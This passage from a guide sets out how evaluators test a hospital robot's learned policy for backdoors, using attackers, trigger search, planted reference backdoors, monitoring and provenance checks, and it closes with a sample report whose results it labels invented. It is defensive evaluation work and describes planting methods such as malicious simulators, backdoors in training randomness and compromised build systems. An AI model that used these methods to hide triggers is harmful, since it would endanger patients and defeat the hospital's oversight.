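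The evaluators next measure the clean and tail scores by running 30,000 independent episodes in a simulator that the supplier did not provide. They record the mean return, CVaR, safety cost and every unacceptable outcome. If an outcome never occurs, then by the rule of three its rate under the simulated conditions is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. This step can disqualify a poor policy before anyone spends weeks attacking it.

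They then train a separate set of attackers for each unacceptable outcome. The first attackers have full access to the network and observations, and later ones can do only what a visitor could. If only the first attackers succeed, the hospital may be able to respond by securing the sensors. If a simulated visitor can make the robot unlock its drawer, the hospital shouldn't deploy the robot, even if nobody planted the weakness.

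The trigger search covers patches in the camera image and short sequences of movement by people nearby. The evaluators score each candidate trigger on the listed outcomes as well as the return. If a candidate still works on fresh episodes, retraining against that one trigger isn't enough to clear the policy.

For the comparison with reference policies, a separate team trains 20 clean policies and 20 with different planted backdoors, without telling the searchers which are which. The clean ones show how a policy without a backdoor reacts to each candidate trigger. All 40 can help train a weight classifier and are also used to measure how well the trigger search works. If the search finds 18 of the 20 planted backdoors, its estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 68 to 99 per cent. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a pass multiplies the odds of a backdoor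 by 0.105 if the detection rate is 90 per cent, but by 0.34 if it is 68 per cent.

Before deployment, the evaluators test the monitoring by running a reference policy with its known trigger present and checking whether the alarm and fallback activate before any harm occurs. After deployment, the robot should be taken out of service after any alarm until someone has examined the recording.

| Step | Access point covered | Result that stops deployment | What remains untested |
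| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | All four, on paper | A likely adversary has access that the hospital can neither test nor block | Adversaries and goals nobody listed |
| Clean and tail scores | None; ordinary use only | Failures or safety costs exceed the agreed limit | Triggers absent from ordinary episodes |
| Trained attackers | Observations; people and objects nearby | Realistic attacks cause an unacceptable outcome too often | Stronger attackers and larger changes |
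| Trigger search | Observations; people and objects nearby | A trigger works repeatedly on this policy but not on clean ones | Longer triggers, other kinds of trigger, unlisted behaviour |
| Reference policies | Training and weights | A strong warning that further tests can't explain | Backdoors unlike the planted ones |
| Monitoring | Observations; people and objects nearby, during use | The alarm comes too late, or false alarms make the robot unusable | Triggers that look ordinary; attacks that need only a step or two |

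### Provenance

All of these tests examine the policy itself, and an undetectable backdoor would pass them. Provenance records, which document where the policy came from and how the supplier made it, are separate evidence that can lower the base rate. If good records reduce the probability of a backdoor from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent before testing, that reduction applies to undetectable backdoors too, provided the records cover the way an adversary would plant them.

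The supplier should publish a digitally signed hash of the weights file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so the hospital can confirm that the robot is running the file the supplier released and the evaluators tested. This would catch edits made to the weights after release, which might barely affect the return. Vyas and colleagues prove a bound on that effect, which implies that an edit is harder to notice when the altered connections matter less to ordinary behaviour. A matching hash is no evidence of what happened to the weights before the supplier signed the file.

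The evaluators need the exact version of the simulator used in training, preferably with its source code. The malicious simulator built by Rathbun and colleagues leaves the physics unchanged but sometimes carries out a different action from the one the policy chose. If the supplier kept detailed logs, the evaluators could replay a sample of training steps in a trusted simulator and look for mismatches.

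The records should identify the source of all training data and any later changes to it. With the data, code and settings, the evaluators could repeat part of the training, but they also need to know where the random numbers came from, since a supplier can hide a backdoor in them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the numbers, the supplier could prove that it generated them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Proving that the whole training run was correct takes much more computation than the run itself. It also works only if the customer has specified the training method, and a hospital buying a finished policy hasn't done that.

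The software that turns a checked network into the program on the robot needs checking too. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that a compromised build system can reinsert a backdoor into a clean model. It recommends builds that other people can reproduce exactly, with a chain of hashes linking each stage to the next.

Provenance can also establish who trained a model. Bogdanov and colleagues note that their hidden key could serve as proof of ownership that anyone could check with two queries to the model. This would help the hospital confirm who the supplier is, but a dishonest supplier could provide the same proof.

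The hospital should refuse the policy if the hash doesn't match or the supplier can't account for the weights. Missing training records are more common and harder to judge. They don't change the base rate, so the hospital might accept them for a slow robot with a separate collision-avoidance system but not for a surgical robot.

### Wording the result

"The policy has no backdoor" claims more than any of this evidence can support. "No test can rule out a backdoor" is true, but it would be equally true if nobody had tested the policy. A useful report on the hospital's robot, with invented results, might read:

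> We tested the delivery policy whose file hash appears in the appendix, with its monitor and backup controller running. The robot hit nobody in 30,000 independent simulated episodes without an adversary, which puts its collision rate below 1 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence, for the corridors and crowds we simulated. We also trained 600 attackers that could direct two people and move three objects. In 1,000 fresh episodes, the strongest made the robot leave its permitted area three times. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval for that rate is 0.9 per cent, below the agreed limit of 1 per cent. We searched for backdoor triggers consisting of up to 40 steps of movement by one person, or a printed patch up to 30 cm wide, and found none. The same search found 18 of 20 backdoors that a separate team had planted in similar policies, and raised no false alarms on 20 clean ones. We did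 not test longer triggers, altered lidar data or backdoors designed to evade our search. The weights match the supplier's signed release, and we inspected the simulator's source code, but we could not verify the random numbers that the supplier used in training. These results support using the robot in the corridors we simulated, with the monitor running, but they do not show that the policy has no backdoor. They no longer apply if anyone changes the weights, sensors, monitor or backup controller.
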